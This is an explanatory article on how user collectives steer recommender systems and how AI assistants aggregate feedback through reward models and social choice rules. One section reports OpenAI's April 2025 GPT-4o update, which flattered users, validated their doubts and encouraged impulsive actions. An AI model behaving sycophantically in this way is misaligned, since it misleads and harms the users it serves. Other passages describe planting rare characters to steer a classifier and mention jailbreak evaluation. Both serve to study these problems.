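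Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group of users could steer a language model that tagged résumés with skills, using almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. Members of the group planted an unusual character in their résumés. When they could also change the skill labels, fewer than 100 altered résumés gave a near-perfect success rate. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. Adding random errors to other people's labels reduced the number needed, as the theory predicts, because those résumés then competed less strongly with the group's signal.

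These results show that small groups can steer a model, but doing so in this case was easier than changing a feed. The planted character only had to affect résumés that contained it, whereas people promoting a song or a book have to reach strangers who have shown no interest in it.

### Why a recommender loses minority tastes first

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, model that harder case. Their model contains three tables, each with a row for every user and a column for every item:

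- **True preferences:** how much each user personally likes each item.
- **Revealed preferences:** how much each user interacts with each item. Someone who wants to help an author can give a high rating to a book they have no interest in.
- **Estimated preferences:** the simplified version of the revealed preferences that the system manages to learn and uses to pick each user's top item.

The system has to simplify because no platform can show every item to every user. In the model, it splits the revealed preferences into patterns, each linking some users to some items. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, and the system keeps only the patterns whose strength exceeds a fixed threshold. A platform with less time or computing power has a higher threshold.

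Suppose eight users each give the same popular item a rating of 1, two other users each give the same niche item a rating of 1, and nobody rates anything else. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the number of users in it, so the popular pattern has a strength of √8, or 2.83, and the niche pattern √2, or 1.41. A system that keeps only the stronger pattern estimates a rating of zero on every item for the two niche users. The system breaks ties in favour of popular items, so it recommends the popular item to them.

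A minority loses out here because it is the smaller group and likes different things from everyone else. The system has no bias against the niche item itself. If nine people liked it instead of two, its pattern would have a strength of 3, and a system with room for one pattern would leave out the other eight users' taste. If the two niche users also liked the popular item, the system could at least recommend that to them accurately.

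Fedorova and colleagues prove the general result for the case where everyone rates honestly. When the majority and the minority like entirely different items, and the limit falls between the minority's strongest pattern and the majority's weakest, every majority user gets their favourite and every minority user gets a popular item they don't care for.

The clean split is a simplification, because real systems fill in a table with many missing ratings instead of simplifying a complete one. Fedorova and colleagues show that minority tastes can still vanish if a few key ratings are missing, in some cases as few as 2 out of 100. But they acknowledge that this is only one of several ways to complete the table, so a real system might not lose those tastes.

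### When a boost repairs the loss

Majority users can try to rescue the niche item by giving it ratings they don't mean. Suppose the system in the small example has a limit of 1.5, so it narrowly discards the niche pattern.

| What the eight majority users do | Strength of the weaker pattern | What they get | What the two niche users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate honestly | 1.41 | Popular item | Popular item |
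| Four rate the niche item 0.5 | 1.52 | Popular item | Niche item |
| All eight rate it 0.5 | 1.24 | Popular item | Popular item |
| Four rate it 1.5 | 1.82 | Niche item for those four, popular item for the rest | Niche item |

When four people boost moderately, the niche users get what they want and nobody is worse off. In the third row, more support makes things worse because the niche item looks like something that fans of the popular item also quite like. The two items become harder to tell apart, and the system merges them into one pattern.

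In the last row the boost is too large. To help the two users who want the niche item, the four boosters rated it above their real favourite, so the system now gives all four boosters an item they don't want.

Fedorova and colleagues give conditions that guarantee a boost will work. They consider a niche item whose fans like nothing else, and a collective of majority users who all give it the same false rating, b. The rating must be above zero and below the *lowest* top rating of any majority user, so that nobody's favourite changes. The limit must also satisfy

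limit² < min(W², b²m + T) − b × √n × A

W is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, m is the number of boosters, and T is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans. The boost raises b²m + T, which measures the item's support. The part after the minus sign is the penalty for making the item resemble popular ones, where n is the number of popular items and A is the largest total rating that the boosters give to any one of them.

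Suppose there are 16 popular books, each with 100 separate fans who rate it 1, and a niche book with 20 fans who do the same. The popular patterns each have a strength of 10 and the niche pattern about 4.5. The system discards patterns weaker than 6, so it drops the niche one. Now suppose 20 fans of each popular book, 320 people in all, rate the niche book 0.5. The support term is 0.25 × 320 + 20 = 100. Subtracting the term for overlap with the popular books, 0.5 × 4 × 20 = 40, leaves 60, which is well above 6² = 36, so the system keeps the niche pattern. The boost works because the boosters like different popular books, so the niche book doesn't become tied to any one of them.

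In this example, the formula guarantees success for any boost between about 0.38 and 0.8. A boost outside that range may still succeed, as in the small example, where four people succeeded although the formula did not guarantee it. With a boost above 1, however, all 320 boosters would get the niche book instead of their favourite.

The group would struggle to find that range because it depends on the platform's limit and other people's tastes, which users can't observe. Fedorova and colleagues provide a short algorithm for choosing b and prove that it tolerates modest errors in estimates of these factors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) address this problem more generally in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*. They argue that collectives need to estimate their effect before they act, because altering their own data may be risky.

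### A simulated campaign for neglected authors

TikTok users have organised campaigns to interact more with books by marginalised authors because they believed the platform was suppressing these authors. Fedorova and colleagues simulated a similar campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users. For each reader, the model was given four young-adult books published in 2015 and had to pick the two that the reader had added to their shelf.

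The model trained on unaltered data recommended at least one correct book to 98.8% of the test readers, but it served readers of less popular authors poorly. The researchers picked ten authors whom the model rarely recommended correctly and altered the data of 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. In the altered data, each of these users added a 2015 book by one of the ten authors to their shelf and interacted with older books by one, three or seven of the ten.

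The test then offered the authors' real readers the right book alongside books by popular authors. The model recommended the right author in 47 of 149 cases before the campaign, and in 145 with the mildest version of the campaign. For the novelist Matthew Crow, the number rose from 1 of 15 readers to all 15. Asking each participant to boost more authors did not improve the results further.

The effect was large, but the campaign involved 80% of the people who read popular books, and no real movement is likely to recruit that many. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to work too, although they did not test any. They also report that overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%, but this is weak evidence that other readers were spared unwanted books. The wrong options in that test were random titles from 2015, and probably few of them were among the ten that the campaign promoted.

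Fedorova and colleagues also surveyed 100 US users of recommendation platforms in May 2025, and 32 said they had tried to influence other people's feeds. Twenty had interacted with something so that others would see it, and 20 had avoided interacting so that others would not. Eight of these users had done both. Most of those who interacted wanted to promote creators or causes they supported, while some of those who held back were trying to limit misinformation or political posts. The sample was small and came from a paid survey site, so the true share could be quite different. The questions were about individual efforts, and the results do not show that these users coordinated or had any effect.

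### Placing one song in the right position

Much smaller groups can succeed if they choose carefully where to act. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans of a new artist who each add one song to a playlist. The study took a transformer model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, then suggests songs to continue a playlist.

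Their measure, *amplification*, is the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means the song gets recommendations in proportion to the fans' numbers.

| Share of playlists changed | Same position in every playlist | Random position | Straight after the playlist's rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
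| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | At most 0.02 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | At most 0.07 | 4.3 | 10.7 |

The method in the last column exploits the same weakness as the rare watermark. Almost half the songs in the data appear in only one playlist, so the model has very little evidence about what should follow them. If fans put the new song right after a rare one, their playlist may be the only evidence of what follows that rare song. A second method, placing the new song just before whichever song is most common in the fans' playlists, worked better for larger groups.

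For 200 playlists, an amplification of 22.8 means that the model recommends the song for about 0.5% of other playlists. That share is small, but it could matter a great deal to an unknown musician.

Fans need to know which songs are rare in the training data, which platforms don't publish. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used public stream counts from 2024 as a substitute, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A collective with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information, and one with 0.1% achieved about half.

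The list of recommendations has a fixed length, so the new song displaces another song each time it appears. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the displaced songs came from all levels of popularity, and no other artist suffered disproportionately. Recommendations became only slightly less accurate for listeners. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, the drop in accuracy was equivalent to the new song displacing a relevant one in fewer than 15% of its appearances.

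This result applies to one song and one group of fans. If the fans of 1,000 artists all used the method, they would compete for the same recommendations, and artists without organised fans would presumably be recommended less. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists, or one person who controls many playlists, could also use the method. The simulation also leaves out any response by the company.

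### People who never agreed

A collective can influence the pool, but it does so by changing the feeds of people who did not join. In the earlier example, Ana's friends filled her feed with betting clips by liking them. A betting company could recruit 300 people to do the same on purpose, and the system could not distinguish them from readers helping a neglected author.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that an effective boost leaves no user worse off, but the proof depends on how the model measures losses. Suppose the 16-book example also has ten readers whose only interest is a second niche book. Their pattern has a strength of about 3.2, so the system discards it and gives them whichever book has the highest total rating. Before the campaign, they get one of the popular books, which has a total of 100. Afterwards, they get the boosted book, which has a total of 180. The model records no loss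 because they like neither book, but real readers might well have preferred the popular one.

This doesn't make every campaign wrong. Ordinary likes also change strangers' feeds without their consent, and a system trained on honest ratings was already failing the 20 readers of the first niche book. But organisers change other people's feeds deliberately, and they are even less accountable to those people than the platform is. A campaign is easier to defend when it displaces little that people wanted and each participant makes one small change to their own playlists, as in the playlist simulation. Fedorova and colleagues note that bots or coordinated negative reviews could exploit the same dependence between users.

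The platform may benefit from the campaign. If it values accurate recommendations, it gains because the niche book's fans now get the right book. If it values engagement, it gains from the false ratings themselves. In the 16-book example, honest ratings add up to 1,620, and the campaign adds 320 × 0.5 = 160, an increase of about 10%. The campaign therefore gives the company more activity to sell advertising against, even if users think they are resisting the algorithm. The company might lose if advertisers paid for knowledge of people's real tastes, since 320 readers now appear to like a book they don't care about. Fedorova and colleagues accept that collective action could harm platforms with other goals.

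Participants make a small effort that benefits other people. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes *free-riding*, in which people leave the effort to others, as a long-standing obstacle to collective action. A fan can enjoy a favourite artist's success without adding the artist's song to a playlist, but if every fan reasons that way, nobody adds it.

### When two groups act at once

A popular platform is likely to attract several campaigns, whose organisers may not know about one another. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Each planted its own unusual character to get résumés classified under a job of its choice. In some cases, groups that succeeded almost 100% of the time when acting alone succeeded about 25% of the time when both acted.

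The worst clashes could occur even between groups that wanted different things. In one case, two groups used different characters and had different target jobs, but still undermined each other. This was probably because the language model's software for splitting text into units treated the two rare characters as identical, so the groups were sending the same signal with contradictory meanings. One group needed about twice as many members as the other to succeed. When the groups used characters that appeared occasionally in ordinary résumés, they did not clash, and at low levels of participation at least one did better with the other present.

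Groups are advised to choose a rare signal because ordinary data interferes with it less, but a model may not distinguish it from another group's rare signal. Neither group could have discovered this problem by looking only at its own résumés.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10, 20 and 50 people on MovieLens. Promoters gave their ten chosen films the top rating, and demoters gave theirs the lowest. Two groups helped each other when both promoted or both demoted films, but they hindered each other when one promoted and the other demoted, even though the researchers had drawn the groups from users with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how alike its members were. When demoting films, groups made up entirely of similar people tended to do slightly worse than mixed ones.

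These experiments were small and used older kinds of model, so the exact numbers may not carry over. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how several groups' sizes and goals interact when they try to influence the same classifier. The follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), gives each group a way to calculate a bound on its influence with only partial knowledge of the others. That would help organisers decide whether a campaign is worth starting.

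### Cooperatives and third-party feeds

Campaigns like these have no formal rules for making decisions. Whoever proposes the song or author sets the goal, and other people choose whether to join. More permanent organisations can settle in advance who decides and whose feeds change.

| | Who sets the goal | Whose feeds or results change | What the platform still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal campaign | The organisers and those who join | Anyone who uses the shared system | The model, and whether to discount the campaign's data |
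| Data cooperative that filters results | The cooperative suggests settings, and each member can change them | Members only | The results that reach the filter |
| Data cooperative that coordinates a data strike | The cooperative, if enough members go along | Potentially everyone | The model and all the remaining data |
| Custom feed on Bluesky | The person who runs the feed | People who open that feed | Most users' data, and how easy feeds are to find |

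A *data cooperative* is a membership organisation that represents users in their dealings with companies that rely on their data. Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022), in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, compare it to a trade union. One user who threatens to leave a platform has no bargaining power, but a large membership might. The cooperative could coordinate a *data strike*, in which members withhold or delete their data. It could also direct members' data to companies they approve of.

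A data strike is harder to win than the analogy with a labour strike suggests. Striking workers stop production, but when users withhold their data, the platform keeps nearly everything it has already learned. It also hardly needs their data if it can learn the same pattern from a small but typical group, as with the clock restoration fans. The threat is more serious if the strikers have unusual tastes that the platform can't learn from anyone else, or if they also take their attention elsewhere, which costs the company advertising revenue.

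Malchik and Feigenbaum's own, more modest prototype reorders web search results on the member's computer, using labels such as "has a pop-up" that come from the cooperative, other sources and the member. A label the member likes can double a result's score, and one they dislike can halve it. The member's own labels overrule everyone else's, and a source that disagrees with more trusted sources at least half the time loses all its influence. The member therefore benefits from other people's labelling while keeping the final say, which few feeds allow. A similar filter for feeds would not affect non-members, but it could only rearrange what the platform sent.

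Bluesky goes further by letting outsiders build feeds. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 people who run custom feeds there and two developers of feed-building tools, and analysed 88,302 feeds. They distinguish the power to host a feed, to curate it by setting its rules, and to contribute posts to it. On TikTok, the company hosts and curates the "For You" feed, and users can contribute posts but can't make them appear. On Bluesky, different people can hold these powers.

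In most cases, the power to curate passes from the company to one volunteer. Subscribers can't send comments directly through the feed, and creators say they rarely hear from anyone. Several creators act on the suggestions they do get, but they make the final decision. The creator of one academic feed expects posts about the bombing of hospitals to offend some people, but keeps them because they are medically relevant. Subscribers who disagree can switch to another feed, so they have more choice than on TikTok, but they don't get a vote on how a feed is curated.

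Some feed creators let other people help curate. One lets any user add a post to the feed by replying to that post with a keyword. Another works with a team of moderators who each cover a scientific field. People can also contribute to a feed without knowing it. Most of the creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed select posts by keyword, so someone who mentions a board game may get replies from strangers who found the post through a board-game feed. One creator considers this a strength because it brings in newcomers. The person who wrote the post has not agreed to be included, though they could hardly expect to control who reads it on a public network.

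The choice of feeds is also narrower than it looks from the total. Only 49,069 of the feeds had at least one like, which Zhou and colleagues use as a stand-in for a subscription. Half of those had three likes or fewer, and just 121 had more than 1,000. Creators work unpaid, and the developer of one widely used tool said that donations no longer cover its server costs. Bluesky has better data for its own "Discover" feed than feed developers have for theirs, including clicks and views, although it has begun to share more of this data with them. New users may never learn that custom feeds exist, because the app does little to point them out.

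As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised feed called "For You" became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Its popularity suggests that many people who can choose their own algorithm still want one that predicts their tastes. They can switch to another feed without leaving Bluesky, but someone else sets the rules for "For You" while they use it.

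## How AI assistants combine feedback from many users

On Bluesky, two users with opposite tastes can each open a feed that suits them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT also learn from many people's likes and dislikes, but a company usually trains one model for many users. If Ana prefers short answers and Ben prefers long ones, training determines how long an answer will be when neither of them has said what they want. Turning many people's differing preferences into one score, ranking or decision is called *aggregation*.

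### From judgements to scores

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company shows a person two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It pools many people's judgements to fit a *reward model*, which scores an AI system's answers to guide the system's training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it.

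The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the judgements:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. The prediction rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3.

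To fit the reward model, the company looks for scores that make the judgements it collected as likely as possible, by minimising

Σ log(1 + e^−(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)))

where the sum runs over every judgement from everybody. In matrix factorisation, each term of the sum included a vector for the user who gave the rating. Here no term contains anything about the person, so if Ana and Ben disagree, the fit treats them like one person who can't make up their mind.

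The company then trains the assistant to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(k × score)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. With a large k, a small gap in scores can make a big difference to what users see.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

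People often choose between answers for reasons that are missing from the reward model's data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these reasons *hidden context*. They imagine a chatbot that advises US students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. The reward model has no data on users' incomes, so it learns to score answers higher when they leave out the grant.

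Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that here ranks each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to another answer. If 60% of people rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A, then B ranks first with an average of 70%, ahead of A with 60%, even though most people prefer A.

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average win rate |
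|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If the company had left out C, A would have won by 60% to 40%.

The formula produces this result because no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. If people compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A a score of 1.24 and B a score of 1.55. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. But each answer's average predicted win rate is correct. B's predicted win rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, which average to its true rate of 70%. Halpern and colleagues show that the best fit always matches these averages. Since raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, the answer with the highest average must also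 have the highest score.

The gap between B and A is only about 0.3, but training can enlarge its effect. If k is 10 and the assistant gave A and B equally often before training, it would give B about 20 times as often as A afterwards.

B may still be a reasonable choice, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, though critics object that it can also favour bland ones. Letting the presence of C determine whether A or B wins is harder to defend when nobody ranks C first.

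The outcome also depends on how often C appears. In the example, each answer made up a third of the sample. If C made up less than a fifth, A would come first. This could easily happen by accident, because language models tend to produce the same answer in several wordings. With three versions each of A and B and one of C, A would win, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

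Some companies take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, and discard the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so it would now come first. Processing the data this way can therefore change which answer millions of people receive.

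These results assume unlimited judgements and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features of the answers, much as a recommender calculates ratings from shared vectors, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. This can happen when the two answers differ only slightly in the features the model uses, so fitting other comparisons takes priority.

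Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effects of hidden context in real data. They used a dataset published by Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model fitted to the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. A model fitted to the harmlessness judgements did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. A model fitted to both sets scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

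They then fitted a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where the judgements conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of their range cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The raters in this dataset disagreed because they had different instructions, not necessarily different values. But the experiment shows that a reward model can detect some conflicts without information about who made each judgement.

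### What social choice theory rules out

Economists and political scientists have studied such problems for decades in a field called *social choice theory*. Its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. Arrow also required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that the group's order of A and B depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions.

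The theorem doesn't make fair aggregation impossible. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual lesson that a rule based on rankings must let other options affect the order of A and B to some extent. The influence of C in the example above is therefore a flaw that no acceptable rule of this kind can avoid in every case. But many rules remain, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

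| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count puts C first. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs picks B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever answer the assistant gives, most people prefer another.

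Another theorem is that under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 60–40 example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Users or paid raters could coordinate to do this, as the collectives described earlier coordinate their playlists.

Some rules for combining ratings resist particular kinds of manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer out of 10, with honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. The median is 6 in both cases.

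Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should openly choose a rule for combining feedback instead of accepting whichever rule is implied by the formula used to fit the reward model. For instance, developers could have a jury rank each set of answers, then combine the rankings using a chosen voting rule before fitting a reward model. They could also predict how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer and combine those predictions. Some companies give a model written principles and have it judge answers, but people can disagree about the principles too, so somebody still has to decide whose views to include and how to combine them.

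### How much welfare a shared model can lose

Pairwise judgements record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much benefit users can lose as a result. They define *distortion* as the average benefit users could get from the best possible assistant, divided by the average benefit they get from the one training produces. A distortion of 2 means users get half the benefit they could have had.

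In their model, each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers x and y according to their own version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of x − value of y)))

When β is low, people choose almost at random. When it is high, they nearly always pick the answer they value more. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person judges only one pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

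(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

even with an unlimited number of people. For β = 10, this is about 5.

The proof uses a population whose choices provide no useful information. Suppose 9% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 91% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. With β = 10, the minority choose A nearly every time. The majority hardly care, so they still choose it about 45% of the time. Every pair of answers therefore splits 50–50, and no method can tell A from the rest, even though A's average value is 0.09, five times the 0.018 of any other answer.

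Standard reward modelling can do worse than this minimum. If training picks the top-scoring answer, its worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as β, roughly twice the minimum. Gölz and colleagues can only guarantee that it stays below about β² ÷ 4, which is 25 when β is 10. If training must also keep the assistant close to the original model, the worst case grows exponentially. Fitting the reward model may sacrifice accuracy on two answers that people rarely compared, and the assistant may then have to choose between those two.

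A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum in both settings. It trains the assistant without scores, so that people would, on average, prefer its answers at least half the time over those from any other way of answering. In the 60–40 example, the assistant always gives A, which beats both other answers. In the 23-voter example, no answer beats both others, so the assistant gives A 3 times in 11, B 7 times and C once.

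These bounds describe the worst case, so a method with a better bound can still do worse for a particular group of people. If the 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% valued B at 1 and A at 0, B's average would be 0.94 and A's only 0.6. The Borda count would then serve people better than Nash learning. The loss can also be small even when distortion is high, as in the proof's example, where it is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

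A 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two equal groups disagree strongly. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two judgements instead of one can be enough to distinguish these cases. The time a person takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of a case in which users' feedback helped to make its assistant, ChatGPT, worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for most users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

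Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI already combined several weighted reward signals, much as X weights likes and replies. In an early assessment, it said the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that other parts of the update had contributed, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, but it did not publish a test that separated their effects.

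OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and relied on the users' response instead. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

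Unlike the failure in the Borda example, this one did not require users to disagree. Even if everyone had identical tastes, they might all press thumbs-up on flattery and still be worse off for receiving it, so a better voting rule would not have fixed the problem. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode does show that pooled feedback can affect users who gave none, since people who had never pressed either button received the same update as those who had. Only OpenAI could restore the earlier version, which it did for everyone in about a day. In its first statement, the company also promised more personalisation to give users greater control over how ChatGPT behaves.

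### Personalised reward models

A shared reward model handles opposite preferences badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The shared model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. A personalised reward model gives the same answer different scores for different people. Few people will judge hundreds of answers to train one, so researchers have borrowed collaborative filtering from recommender systems.

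*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of scoring components from many users' judgements. To score an answer for a particular user, the system combines the answer's component scores using that user's weights, just as a recommender multiplies a user vector by an item vector. With two components, for example, one might roughly measure thoroughness and the other plain language.

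| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Ana's score (weights 0.2 and 0.8) | Ben's score (weights 0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Short answer | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Ana gets the short answer and Ben gets the long one. When a new user arrives, the system keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights, so a few judgements from that user can be enough. But if the company later refits the components on other people's judgements, and the long answer's second number rises from 1 to 2, Ana's score for that answer becomes 2.2. She now gets the long answer, even though her weights have not changed.

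In LoRe, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. An answer that scores lower than another on every component will therefore score lower for every user, whatever judgements they give. Such an answer resembles the films that no user vector could rank first.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) draws on similar users more directly. It links people to the answers they liked or disliked and learns a vector for each person from these links. For a new user, it finds people who liked some of the same answers and averages their vectors, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices best match the new user's own. Suppose Ana is new, and the system gives Ben a weight of 0.7 and Carla 0.3. If one entry is 0.2 in Ben's vector and 0.6 in Carla's, it will be 0.32 in Ana's. This average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it combines, so if Ana's taste is more extreme than that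 of the people she is matched with, the system can't represent it until it fits a vector for her directly.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated users divided equally among groups with different priorities, such as honesty or helpfulness. With four groups and 16 judgements from each new user, the smaller of their two models correctly predicted new users' choices 61.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a shared reward model. In a test with two groups, the shared model was right 75% of the time when the groups agreed and 50% when they disagreed, which is no better than chance.

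*One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes another approach, which uses many people's data to learn a starting point from which the system can adapt quickly to each new user. Ana's model would therefore start from a point set by other people's behaviour, then change as much as her own judgements required.

### Whether personalisation works for real people

Bose and colleagues reported that on PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, LoRe's accuracy for new users was 71%, compared with 61% for a shared model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) got lower figures when they tried to replicate LoRe in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that a bug in the released data-preparation code had affected the published accuracies.

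Eldagla and colleagues built their own version, which separates what all users share from what is particular to each user. On Community Alignment, another dataset of real people's judgements, it predicted choices 3 percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model. All of this gain came from the shared part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even though the typical user had made 225 judgements. For newcomers with five judgements, adding a personal part made predictions 1.2 points worse than treating them like everyone else. The personal part did not reliably help on PRISM either.

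They tested whether their method could detect personal tastes by using simulated users with known preferences. For these users, a model of the user's own taste was about 40 points more accurate than a model of someone else's. The method may still miss real differences that are weaker or take another form. Even so, the results suggest that a system with separate weights for each person may still give everyone much the same assistant.

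People do differ in what they want from an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that best meets a particular user's stated needs. Without information about the user, the best models are still right 70–75% of the time, because many personal criteria overlap with general ones such as clarity. A model that receives the user's own criteria is right about 98–99% of the time. A score near 100% is expected, since the benchmark uses those criteria to define the right answer, but the gap suggests that the difficulty lies in learning what a person wants from a few judgements, and that telling the assistant directly may work better.

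### Accuracy for people with rare preferences

Personalised models that learn from everyone can, like recommenders, serve people with common tastes best. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PAFO* on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. The first method is a standard Bradley–Terry model, the next three are personalised, and PAFO is the researchers' remedy.

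| Method | Personal-LLM, rare preferences | Personal-LLM, common preferences | DSP, rare preferences | DSP, common preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

VPL and GPO do much worse on DSP than random guessing, which would be right half the time, for people with rare preferences. This suggests that they apply the majority's taste to people who want the opposite. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which common preferences supply more judgements, and more consistent ones, so they dominate training even when the model can represent individual differences.

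The proposed remedy first trains a specialised model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate whichever specialised model suits the user. This raised accuracy for rare preferences with almost no loss of accuracy for anyone else, but a 16-point gap remained on Personal-LLM. The company must also know each person's group during training, though not afterwards. That may be difficult if people with a rare preference have nothing else in common.

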